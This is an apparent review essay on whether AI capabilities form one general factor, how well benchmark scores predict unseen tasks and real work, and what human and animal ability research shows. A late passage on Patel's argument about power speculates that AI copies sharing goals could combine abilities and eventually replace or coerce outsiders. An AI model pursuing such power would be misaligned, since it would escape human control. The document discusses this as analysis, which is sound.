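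The factor is still useful in Thomson's model, because the sum of all 1,000 abilities correlates with each test at 0.71, as a true general ability would if the tests correlated with each other at 0.5. But improving a true general ability would raise every score, while improving a few of the small abilities in Thomson's model would raise scores only on the tests that use them. In his model, a new kind of task that uses only abilities from outside the original 1,000 would also not correlate with the old tests. The factor therefore might not predict scores that researchers leave out when computing it, and *One Capability or Many?* tests directly whether it does.

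Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, mutualism, in 2006. In their model, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more mathematics from books. In a simple version with two skills, each person has an independent starting talent for each, and every point of one skill adds m points to the other. Once both skills have settled, their correlation is 2m/(1 + m²), which is 0.47 when m is 0.25. Mutualism would justify more optimism about generality than Thomson's model does, because improving one ability would improve others.

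Epoch AI draws a similar distinction for AI. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for them all because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though such training might also improve other abilities.

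Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test that developers haven't prepared for and checking whether its scores correlate with those on other benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues may have run such a test. They gave ten models picture puzzles that involve working out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores correlated at just 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Current models are also worse with images than with text, so the puzzles may mainly have measured how well the models perceive images.

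If developers stopped spending on some tasks, progress on popular tasks would still carry over to them in the deep world. In the contingent world, AI would keep improving across the board only while developers kept paying for each improvement.

### Weaker and stronger systems

Spearman noticed that the correlations between tests were weaker among more able people. In one comparison, the mean correlation was 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a group of normal ability. If AI followed the same pattern, a general score would predict particular abilities less well as systems improved.

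Psychologists still dispute the finding. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) describes the objection that the tests are too easy for able people, who can solve many of the problems without much thought. When Fogarty and Stankov gave the more able group harder problems in 1995, the pattern reversed. Another objection is that scores often vary less within able groups, which by itself lowers correlations.

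Hernández-Orallo looked for the pattern in 23 programs from a 2015 competition in playing unfamiliar video games. Across 245 game levels, the mean correlation was only 0.106, and a single factor explained 22% of the variance. The programs were mostly specialists, even though the competition was meant to encourage general ones. Correlations were not clearly higher or lower among the better programs. Matching stronger programs with harder levels gave some signs that correlations rose, but most of the increases were too small to distinguish from chance.

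A second experiment used hundreds of small, randomly generated programs in 256 very simple worlds made of rows of 0s and 1s. At first the mean correlation was 0.125, perhaps only because every world rewarded programs for being surrounded by 1s. Hernández-Orallo then reversed the reward in half the worlds and let the programs see their rewards, and the correlation fell to 0.004. So not every collection of agents and tasks produces a positive manifold.

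Hernández-Orallo suggested that AI might follow the opposite of Spearman's law, with correlations growing stronger as systems become more capable, provided the tasks are hard enough for them. The rise from 0.1 among the game-playing programs to about 0.7 among language models fits this idea. But the language models, unlike the game-playing programs, share a basic design and much of their training text, which could explain the rise even if ability had no effect.

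## Predicting AI performance on tasks left out of the average

A common factor summarises scores that researchers already have, but someone choosing an AI model wants to know how it will do on tasks that nobody has tried it on. A strong factor doesn't guarantee a good forecast, because researchers choose its weights to fit the scores in their table, including any chance variation. For example, with five models and four tests, some set of weights plus a constant will almost always reproduce the models' scores on a fifth test exactly, even if every score is a random number. Those weights would be useless for predicting a sixth model's score. A harder check is to hide some scores, fit the method to the rest and compare its predictions with the hidden scores.

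The difficulty of this check depends on which scores the researchers hide. A single missing score is fairly easy to predict if the table still shows how that model did on similar tests and how similar models did on that test. Prediction is harder when the model is new, and hardest when the test is new too, because there are no results from other models to show how difficult the test is.

### Hiding one benchmark at a time

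In *One Capability or Many?*, Louis Yiven Zhu of the University of Oxford hid benchmarks one at a time. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs every test itself under the same conditions. On 6 July 2026, Zhu downloaded results for 548 configurations, each a model at one setting, such as a given level of reasoning effort. Of these, 421 had enough scores to include, and 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study.

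Four of the benchmarks imitate paid or practical work. In GDPval, models produce professional work products, which judges compare in pairs. Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of command-line tasks, while τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test whether a model can carry out a simulated customer's request without breaking company policy. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions.

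Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds in advance. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share, above the threshold of half. Release date explained about 50% of the variance in that factor, above the threshold of 30%. Removing the effect of date cut the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, short of the required 15. Zhu reported this as a failure, although the plausible range ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. The four work benchmarks failed to form a factor of their own.

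The remaining hypothesis was that several factors would predict the work benchmarks better than a single index. Zhu trained each method on four-fifths of the 96 configurations, using eleven benchmarks to predict the twelfth, then applied it to the remaining fifth. The factors came from the training configurations alone, so the hidden scores could not influence them.

| Predictor | Variance explained in the hidden work scores |
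|---|---|
| Release date and size | 46% |
| Mean of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| First factor alone | 11% |
| Three factors | 81% |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 80% |

The plain mean predicts left-out tasks very well, explaining 77% of the variance. The formula for predicting one new task from an average gives the same figure for eleven tests that correlate at 0.79, the mean correlation in these data. By that formula, adding more tests of this kind could raise the figure to at most 79%. The typical error was 0.47 standard deviations. If such errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a model predicted to beat another by a full standard deviation will actually do better about 93% of the time. For a predicted lead of a quarter of a standard deviation, that falls to about 65%.

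Using three factors instead of the mean improved predictions by nearly four percentage points. The first factor alone predicted too badly to be a useful baseline, which is strange because it accounts for three-quarters of the shared variance. Zhu notes that the fitting procedure only weakly determines this factor's direction. The gain over the mean appeared with two linear methods, which add up weighted scores, but reversed with two decision-tree methods, which split the models into groups by their scores. The linear result is probably the better guide, because the tree methods fit worse overall and 96 configurations may be too few for them. However, Zhu didn't specify in the plan which method's result would count. Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before downloading the data and published it only afterwards, with the computer's file records as evidence of the timing.

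The success of the plain mean is better supported, since it explained more than 70% of the variance with any of the four methods. Some of that success comes from release date and size, which explain 46% on their own. The predictors also included benchmarks closely related to the hidden one. A harder version of Terminal-Bench remained when Zhu hid Terminal-Bench v2.1, and τ²-Bench remained when Zhu hid τ³-Banking. Zhu did not hide all four work benchmarks together, which would have been a stricter test. Every outcome in the study was a benchmark score, so the result is evidence that scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others.

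### Predicting the scores of a new model

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used their table of public scores to predict the missing ones. When they hid half of each model's known scores, the median error was 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. The completed table ranked 84% of model pairs correctly on a given benchmark, and 92% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* reports a similar median error of 6.3 points for agentic benchmarks.

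The researchers also tested the predictor in a situation closer to real use. For each of 27 models, they trained it only on models released earlier, gave it a few of the new model's scores and had it predict the others. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the error, because the researchers counted each revealed score as a prediction with no error. Some of the models had little more than 20 known scores, so revealing ten meant that almost half of the scores counted as predictions had already been given to the predictor.

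Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictions got worse when they removed benchmarks that correlated at 0.85 or more with the target. Removing every other benchmark in the target's category, such as mathematics, made no detectable difference. A new benchmark is therefore easier to predict if an existing one ranks models the same way, but knowing the new benchmark's subject isn't enough to tell whether one does. They also warn that their method is unreliable for a model whose strengths and weaknesses don't resemble those of any model in the table.

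### One scale for models and tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index tries to do the same job with a single number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which puts models and tests on one scale. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α is large if a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because scores then rise quickly once models reach that difficulty. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, for example, the formula predicts 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

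A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the formula comes as close as possible to 1,324 known scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. We can therefore compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. For the published index, Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, and includes only models with at least four scores.

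When Ho and colleagues hid a tenth of the scores at a time, the formula explained 86% of the variance in the hidden scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Nearly every model does badly on the hardest mathematics benchmark and well on old, easy tests, so a forecaster who knew only each test's difficulty could already explain much of that variance. Within a single benchmark, where only the differences between models matter, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. The errors differed by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

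METR's time horizons were not among the 38 benchmarks in the index, so they provide an outside check on it. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of METR's models to fit a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon. When tested on the remaining models, the line explained 85% of the variance. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, predicted worse than guessing the average, although METR's tasks are mostly about software. Averaging over many tests evidently helped, as the theory of aggregation predicts. But capability and time horizons both rose steadily over these years, so the 85% is weak evidence that the index can separate two models released in the same month.

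Heavy preparation for popular tests could have inflated the index without improving anything else. Ho and colleagues checked this by fitting the index separately to benchmarks that leading companies report and to benchmarks they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so any inflation was probably modest on average.

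For a completely new test, the formula can predict only that models with higher capability will score higher. It cannot predict a model's actual score because it has no estimate of the test's difficulty. Someone who wants to know whether a model will succeed, and not just whether it will do better than other models, first needs to find out how hard the task is.

### Matching abilities to demands

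One way to predict performance on a left-out task is to estimate its difficulty from its content before any model attempts it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a method that rates tasks on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, understanding other minds, five areas of knowledge, and how unusual or long the task is. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and written descriptions define the levels from 1 to 5 and above. A question about a story in which a character looks for a marble where she left it, unaware that someone has moved it, may require level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for working with quantities.

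A language model applied these descriptions to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models and plotted how often each succeeded at each level of demand, which gave each model a profile of 18 abilities. In their simplified example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. Its high ability on the third scale doesn't make up for this, as it would in a single average. To make the actual forecasts, the researchers trained a small statistical model for each AI system that turns a question's demands into a chance of success.

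The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, measures its accuracy as the chance that it assigns a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the AI system got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Across the 15 systems, accuracy ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks, and was only slightly lower, from 0.73 to 0.85, on questions from tasks new to the method. GPT-4o was the most predictable system in both cases.

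Predicting results on single questions is much harder than predicting averages. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a mathematics competition, but Zhou and colleagues point out that using this figure to predict single results would mean assigning the same odds to an easy problem and a very hard one. Because ADeLe predicts results on single questions, its accuracy cannot be compared directly with the percentages for the Epoch index. ADeLe's advantage over methods that learn directly from the text of the questions was greatest on new tasks.

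The ADeLe Team also argues that methods based on differences between models, such as factor analysis, cannot find an ability that every model of a generation has, or one that they all lack, because it explains none of the differences in their scores. Either kind of ability could suddenly matter on a new task. This is a good reason to describe tasks as well as models, but the evidence for ADeLe is getting old. The team first published it in March 2025, so none of the 15 systems is newer than that, and the tasks were individual questions rather than projects that take an agent hours or days.

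### What a single score leaves out

Critics of a single index have pointed to tests that rank models differently. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compares models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often described as a test of intelligence, with their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Models that did better on the puzzles often did not do better in the votes, or on tests of question answering, information extraction or programming. The paper concludes that evaluators should measure generality rather than intelligence, and defines generality as expected performance over a range of tasks.

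Their evidence counts against using one puzzle test as a substitute for general capability, but much less against using an average of many tests, which is close to what they recommend. ARC-AGI is also more informative combined with other benchmarks than alone. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five benchmarks that best predict all the others, ARC-AGI was one of them. Defining generality as an average also brings back the problem of how much weight to give each task.

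A task on which better models do worse is a stronger counterexample. In 2022 Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks that larger language models failed more often than smaller ones, and eleven entries won prizes. One required the model to redefine π as 462 and then give its first digit, and another required it to finish a famous saying with an unexpected word. Larger models had learned the usual value and the usual ending more thoroughly, and were more likely to give them despite the instructions.

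Most of these reversals did not last. Jason Wei and colleagues retested the eleven tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computing, and only four still showed steady decline. On six of them, performance fell as models grew, then recovered. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had also reversed the trend on a task where earlier models judged a bet by its result instead of its odds. Still, anyone who expected the large models of 2022 to do best on these tasks because of their general capability would have been wrong. Such tasks seem rare among the tests people normally use, since 131 of the 133 benchmarks in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table correlate positively with their general score. The contest offered money for exceptions, so it doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary work.

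How often a model guesses is a more persistent gap. Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and, when they don't give the right answer, records whether they decline to answer or state something false. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, then second on the firm's overall index, guessed on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which then led the index, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, which scored nine points below Carbon. The firm ran the models at different effort settings, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but a high place on the index evidently did not guarantee a low rate of guessing.

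This matters to anyone who relies on the answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, but one guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest and the other on 4%. The first gives about 24 false answers and the second about two. Both get the same accuracy score, although 28% of the first model's answers are false, compared with only 3% of the second's. Artificial Analysis's main score for this test subtracts points for false answers, and it was one of the twelve scores that correlated positively in Zhu's study. But such a score combines knowledge with caution, so a model that knows a great deal can score well even if it guesses often.

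### From benchmarks to paid work

There is less evidence for forecasts of AI performance on real work than for forecasts of benchmark scores. GDPval is the closest substitute for real work that has scores for many models. In Zhu's study, three factors explained 88% of the variance in GDPval scores, though some predictions were far off. Grok 4.3 with reasoning switched off scored more than a standard deviation above its prediction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored well below its own.

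A test designed for a particular occupation may predict performance in that occupation somewhat better than a general test does. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares automatically generated benchmarks for individual occupations with GDPval scores for the same occupations, and reports an average rank correlation of 0.67. In most comparisons, the occupational benchmarks predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did, but the analysis covered only ten models, and some results were not statistically significant. GDPval is also a benchmark, with tasks selected and specified in advance.

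*Remote Labor Index* (2025) goes further by using 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including their market prices. The best agents completed fewer than 3% of the projects to an acceptable standard, while scores on tests of computer use were rising quickly. Models have improved a great deal since, so the figure doesn't show what they can do now, but it does show how a forecast can rank models correctly and still misjudge how useful they are. A higher-ranked agent might well have completed more projects than a lower-ranked one, but a client who hired either would almost always have received unacceptable work.

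Researchers cannot yet say how closely a general index follows results of this kind, because too few models have both. The capability scale in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), another paper by Zhu, covers 782 models, but only eleven have GDPval scores and only twelve have *Remote Labor Index* scores. These scores barely affect the scale. A convincing test would give the same real projects to many models released at about the same time.

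## Cognitive ability and success in people and animals

Researchers have about a century of evidence on how well test scores predict people's success, but much less for animals and little yet on how well scores predict an AI system's results in real work. People with higher scores have, on average, better job ratings, chess results, investment returns and pay, but most of these correlations are well below the 0.7 typical between AI benchmarks.

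### Job performance

In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reported a correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance, which became the standard figure in the field. The figure came from Hunter's earlier analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests that the US Employment Service had tried out in hundreds of studies of workers. In jobs of medium complexity, workers' scores correlated at 0.28 with their supervisors' ratings, and Hunter made two corrections that raised this to 0.51.

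One correction allowed for random error in the ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and random disagreement weakens any correlation with the ratings. Hunter assumed that two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.60. Dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 gives 0.36, the estimated correlation if the ratings had no random error.

The other correction allowed for range restriction. A study of employees leaves out the applicants whom the employer rejected, so the employees' scores may vary less than the applicants' did, and this lowers the correlation. Suppose that a test correlates at 0.50 with performance among all applicants, and that a firm hires the top half on the test. The standard deviation of scores among those hired is then only 60% of what it was among applicants, and the correlation among them is only 0.33. A researcher who studies the employees finds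 0.33, although the firm wants to know about the 0.50. The following formula recovers it:

corrected correlation = Ur / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among employees, and U is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the employees'. In the example, U is about 1.66, and the formula corrects the correlation from 0.33 back to 0.50.

Hunter had no data on applicants, so he instead used the spread of scores among workers from all the jobs combined. That spread was about 1.5 times the spread within a typical job, and using it raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.51.

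Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that this correction was far too large because the employers had not used the test to hire anyone. They had presumably relied on interviews and other methods, which correlate with ability at 0.5 at most. Suppose the firm in the example hires the half of applicants who do best in an interview, that interview scores correlate with test scores at 0.5, and that the interview predicts performance only because it partly reflects ability. Among those hired, the standard deviation of test scores is then 8% lower than among all applicants, and the test's correlation with performance falls from 0.50 to 0.47. To restrict the range as much as Hunter supposed, employers would have needed a hiring method that correlated with the test at 0.8 or more.

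Sackett and colleagues therefore kept the correction for unreliable ratings and dropped the one for range restriction. Their average across old and new studies of the battery and two reviews of European studies was 0.31. They admit that they had used the old corrections themselves and taught them to students.

The estimate has since fallen further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. In the last column of the table, we assume that scores and performance follow a bell curve and that we pick two people at random.

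| Estimate | Correlation | Variance explained | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| *A Contemporary Look* | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |

Psychologists still disagree about how much to correct for range restriction. In 2006 Hunter, Schmidt and Le argued that earlier analyses corrected for it too little, and so underestimated the correlation by about 25%. In 2023 Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran defended the older figure because studies of applicants and studies of existing employees find similar correlations, which suggests that both suffer from similar restriction. Sackett, Berry and colleagues replied, in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, that employers in many of the applicant studies had not used the test for hiring either. In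 a 1984 review, Schmitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 among existing employees, 0.30 among applicants whose employers ignored the test, and 0.26 among applicants whose employers used it. We would expect this order if restriction is severe only when the test decides who gets the job.

Sackett and colleagues also had the raw data from a later set of studies of the same battery, with about 38,000 people. When they repeated Hunter's method on these data, the estimated spread of scores was only 6% larger among applicants than among employees. This seems to me the strongest evidence against the old correction, because it applies Hunter's own method to comparable data.

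Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that Sackett's team corrected for range restriction in some hiring methods but not others, which makes the comparison unfair. This is a good reason to doubt the new ranking, which puts structured interviews first, but a weaker reason to return to the earlier figure of 0.51 for ability tests.

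Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity*, suggest why the correlation has fallen. They analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found a steep decline. In the most extreme case, the share of variance explained fell from 42.3% to 2.6%. They attribute the decline to education. Employers increasingly require degrees, which depend partly on ability, so the applicants for any one job differ less in ability than they once did. If this is right, ability may matter as much as ever for a person's career, but more of its effect now comes before they apply for a job.

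### Ratings and hands-on tests

All three estimates in the table depend mainly on supervisors' opinions. Cucina and Hayes argue in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* that supervisors overlook much of what workers know and can do. Some researchers have instead scored workers on sample tasks from the job. In one group of Hunter's studies, ability correlated at 0.49 with these hands-on tests and at 0.27 with ratings, after correcting only for unreliable measurement. In a large US Army study, ability correlated at 0.63 with soldiers' core technical proficiency and at 0.15 with a score based on ratings by supervisors and peers.

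The Army's figure may be inflated in part because its measure of proficiency included written tests of job knowledge, and people who do well on one written test tend to do well on another. But the hands-on results are less affected by this problem. Sackett and colleagues accept that their conclusions apply only to ratings, and add that ability probably predicts training results and technical performance better.

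Reasoning scores correlated at 0.27 with how well nearly 15,000 people shot a handgun at a stationary target, which is higher than the newest estimate for performance in a whole job. Cucina and Hayes find this paradoxical, but the use of supervisor ratings to measure job performance may explain it. A supervisor's rating covers months of work and reflects effort, punctuality and getting along with colleagues, as well as the supervisor's own biases. General ability seems to predict fairly well whether someone can do a task, and less well whether their boss will be pleased with them after a year.

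### Chess players and investors

Federations calculate chess ratings from tournament results, not a supervisor's opinion, so the ratings measure success against other people. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24. At that correlation, if two players are chosen at random, the one with higher cognitive ability is better at chess about 58% of the time. Numerical ability had the highest correlation with chess skill, at 0.35. Visuospatial ability had a surprisingly low correlation of 0.13.

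The correlation with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was much weaker among older and better players. It was 0.32 in samples of young people but 0.11 in samples of adults, and 0.32 among unranked players but 0.14 among ranked ones. The psychologist Anders Ericsson had argued that experts acquire specialised skills that gradually replace general ability. These results partly support that view, but not his stronger claim that IQ and expert performance are unrelated.

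Range restriction could also explain some of the drop, because players in a ranked sample are more alike in chess skill than people in general. They are not necessarily more alike in intelligence, since players in the five studies that reported full IQ scores averaged 120.5 but varied about as much as the general population. An early start matters too. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found in 2007 that players who began by age 12 had a 24% chance of reaching international level, versus 2% for those who began later.

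Financial markets also reward people for doing better than others. *IQ, trading behavior, and performance* (Grinblatt, Keloharju and Linnainmaa, 2012) combined share trading records with two decades of intelligence test scores from nearly every Finnish man of draft age. Investors with high scores were better at choosing shares and timing their trades. They were also less prone to the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen.

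In a 2009 draft, *Do Smart Investors Outperform Dumb Investors?*, the same economists reported that the shares high scorers bought later earned up to 11% more per year than those bought by men with below-average scores. That figure is the top of a range, and it describes purchases, not whole portfolios. The economists adjusted for wealth, age and how often each man traded, but high scorers may still have had better-informed friends and colleagues, so better reasoning may not explain the whole advantage.

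### Leaders and top earners

Sweden also tested its young men for military service. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) used data on more than a million men, including the test scores of those who became chief executives. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for cognitive ability, and in the top 5% on a combination of cognitive ability, height and a psychologist's rating of personality. About one Swedish man in six therefore scored at least as high on the ability test as the median chief executive of a large company, but almost none of these men ran a large company.

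Dal Bó and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, found that elected Swedish politicians scored higher on average than the people they represented in both cognitive ability and leadership. They also scored higher than their own siblings, so family privilege can't fully explain the difference.

The pattern seems to change at the top of the pay scale. In *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (2023), Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol compared the test scores of 59,387 Swedish men with their later wages. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean. The best-paid 1% scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

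Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) appear to contradict this in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* They used four British and American studies that together followed 48,558 people for years. They found no threshold beyond which higher ability stopped being an advantage, and almost no sign that it ever became a disadvantage.

Both findings can be true because the studies grouped people differently. Keuschnigg and colleagues averaged the ability of men at each level of pay, while Brown and colleagues looked at how life turned out for people at each level of ability. If every extra point of ability raised a man's pay a little, but one man in a hundred, chosen at random, inherited a business that paid more than any other job, the top 1% of earners would have only average ability. A higher score would still be worth having at every level. So the plateau is evidence that extreme pay depends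 heavily on things other than ability, not that ability stops helping.

### Patel's argument about power

Asked to define intelligence, Patel said it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The questioner replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

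A narrower definition of intelligence, such as skill with abstract concepts, avoids this result, but the most powerful people are clearly not the most intelligent by that definition. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even less with this kind of intelligence than with height. On this view, games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning. In the real world, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump, for example, is powerful because the US government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people regard that government as legitimate.

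Stalin is a weaker counterexample than he seems. Under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, his office was part of his environment, as a person's legs are, so judging his intelligence would mean asking how well he would have done as a farmer, a chemist or a prisoner, as well as in charge of the Soviet state. Nobody can run that test, but there is no obvious reason to think he would have done better than everyone else across those roles.

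The Swedish data support part of Patel's argument. Chief executives and politicians score above average but far below the top of the ability range, and leadership and personality clearly matter too. The comparison with height also has some basis, since the heads of large companies are taller than average. But these people won elections or promotions in a peaceful democracy, and there are no comparable test scores for dictators.

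One reader replied to Patel that gaining power depends on several traits, including charisma, desire for power and tolerance of risk, so intelligence can be an important cause even if the most powerful person isn't the most intelligent. A calculation supports this. Suppose power depends equally on four unrelated traits, including intelligence. Each trait then correlates with power at 0.5, which is higher than most of the correlations in this section. In a population of a million, the most powerful person will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average in power but, on average, only about 2.4 above average in intelligence, a level that more than 7,000 people will exceed.

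So we should expect physicists not to run the world even if intelligence is a major source of power. The same reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Such a person probably could not, which suggests that intelligence is necessary up to a point, even though other traits decide who wins among the many people with enough of it.

Citing the economist Garett Jones, Patel writes that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, but that a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel thinks a person's intelligence also benefits other people, because smarter societies cooperate and save more.

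That may be true, but national averages would correlate more strongly anyway, because averaging over millions of people removes individual luck. Causation can also run in the other direction, since rich countries have better schools and food, which raise test scores.

Patel concludes that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and that no single AI will outthink the rest of the world. Some respondents accept the emphasis on groups but don't find it reassuring. A single AI is already a kind of group, because it can run as many copies that share memories and communicate more easily than people do. A reader of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that human abilities are spread over many people, so power goes to whoever can direct collective behaviour. An AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and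 run thousands of instances that pursue the same goals.

If copies of an AI really did share goals, they would need much less of the trust that holds a human organisation together. They would still need outsiders to trust them, because a company of copies depends on customers, suppliers, courts and data-centre owners until it can replace them or force them to comply. The reply is therefore strongest for projects that the copies can complete by themselves, such as research or programming, and weaker for the kind of power that Patel describes.

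### Teams

*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley et al., 2010) tested whether some groups are generally more capable than others. Forty groups of three people did a variety of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. A single factor explained 43% of the variance in the groups' scores. The groups then played checkers against a computer, a task outside the original set, and their scores on the factor correlated at 0.52 with how well they played. With so few groups, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.7.

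The members' own intelligence seemed to matter surprisingly little. Across this study and a larger one with 152 groups, the average intelligence of a group's members correlated at only 0.15 with its collective score. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and if nobody dominated the conversation.

Other researchers doubted both findings. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the data from Woolley's team and from later studies, and concluded that a general factor explained too little of the variance on most tasks to be called collective intelligence. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and reported in *Smart groups of smart people* that members' individual IQs accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that taking turns in conversation made no difference.

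The largest analysis so far mostly supports Woolley, who is one of its authors. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found a general factor. How well a group worked together predicted its score better than its members' skill did. However, researchers can observe how well a group works together only after it has started work, so this finding is less useful to a manager assembling a new team.

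For that manager, Bates and Gupta's results suggest choosing the most intelligent people available, whereas Riedl and colleagues' results suggest trying the team out on a few tasks first. Both sides agree that a team's past results partly predict its future ones. None of the teams worked together for long or faced rival teams, and an hour of laboratory puzzles doesn't test most of what makes a company or an army effective.

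### Animals

Researchers have many cognitive tests for animals but seldom know whether the abilities they measure benefit the animal. Poirier and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, found that animals' scores on different cognitive tasks correlate at 0.18 on average. This is close to the 0.2 in the earlier fifty-task example and limits the correlation between predicted and actual performance on a single new task to about 0.42.

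Matzel, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *General Cognitive Ability Predicts Survival-Readiness in Genetically Heterogeneous Laboratory Mice*, asked whether more intelligent mice are also better at staying alive. They gave 56 male mice mazes and puzzles that yielded seven measures of cognitive performance. They then tested the mice on nine tasks that needed no training, such as building a nest, finding and storing food, and avoiding predators. The mice's overall cognitive scores correlated at 0.64 with their overall scores on the untrained tasks.

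That is higher than any of the job-performance estimates in the table, but it is a correlation between two averages, which makes a high value easier to get. Hunger may also have contributed. The researchers restricted the mice's food to motivate them in all the cognitive tests, and several of the survival tasks involved finding food, so a mouse keener to eat could have done well on both. Matzel and colleagues suspect that attention is the link, because the correlations were stronger for tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. The study did not test whether the mice could survive outside a laboratory.

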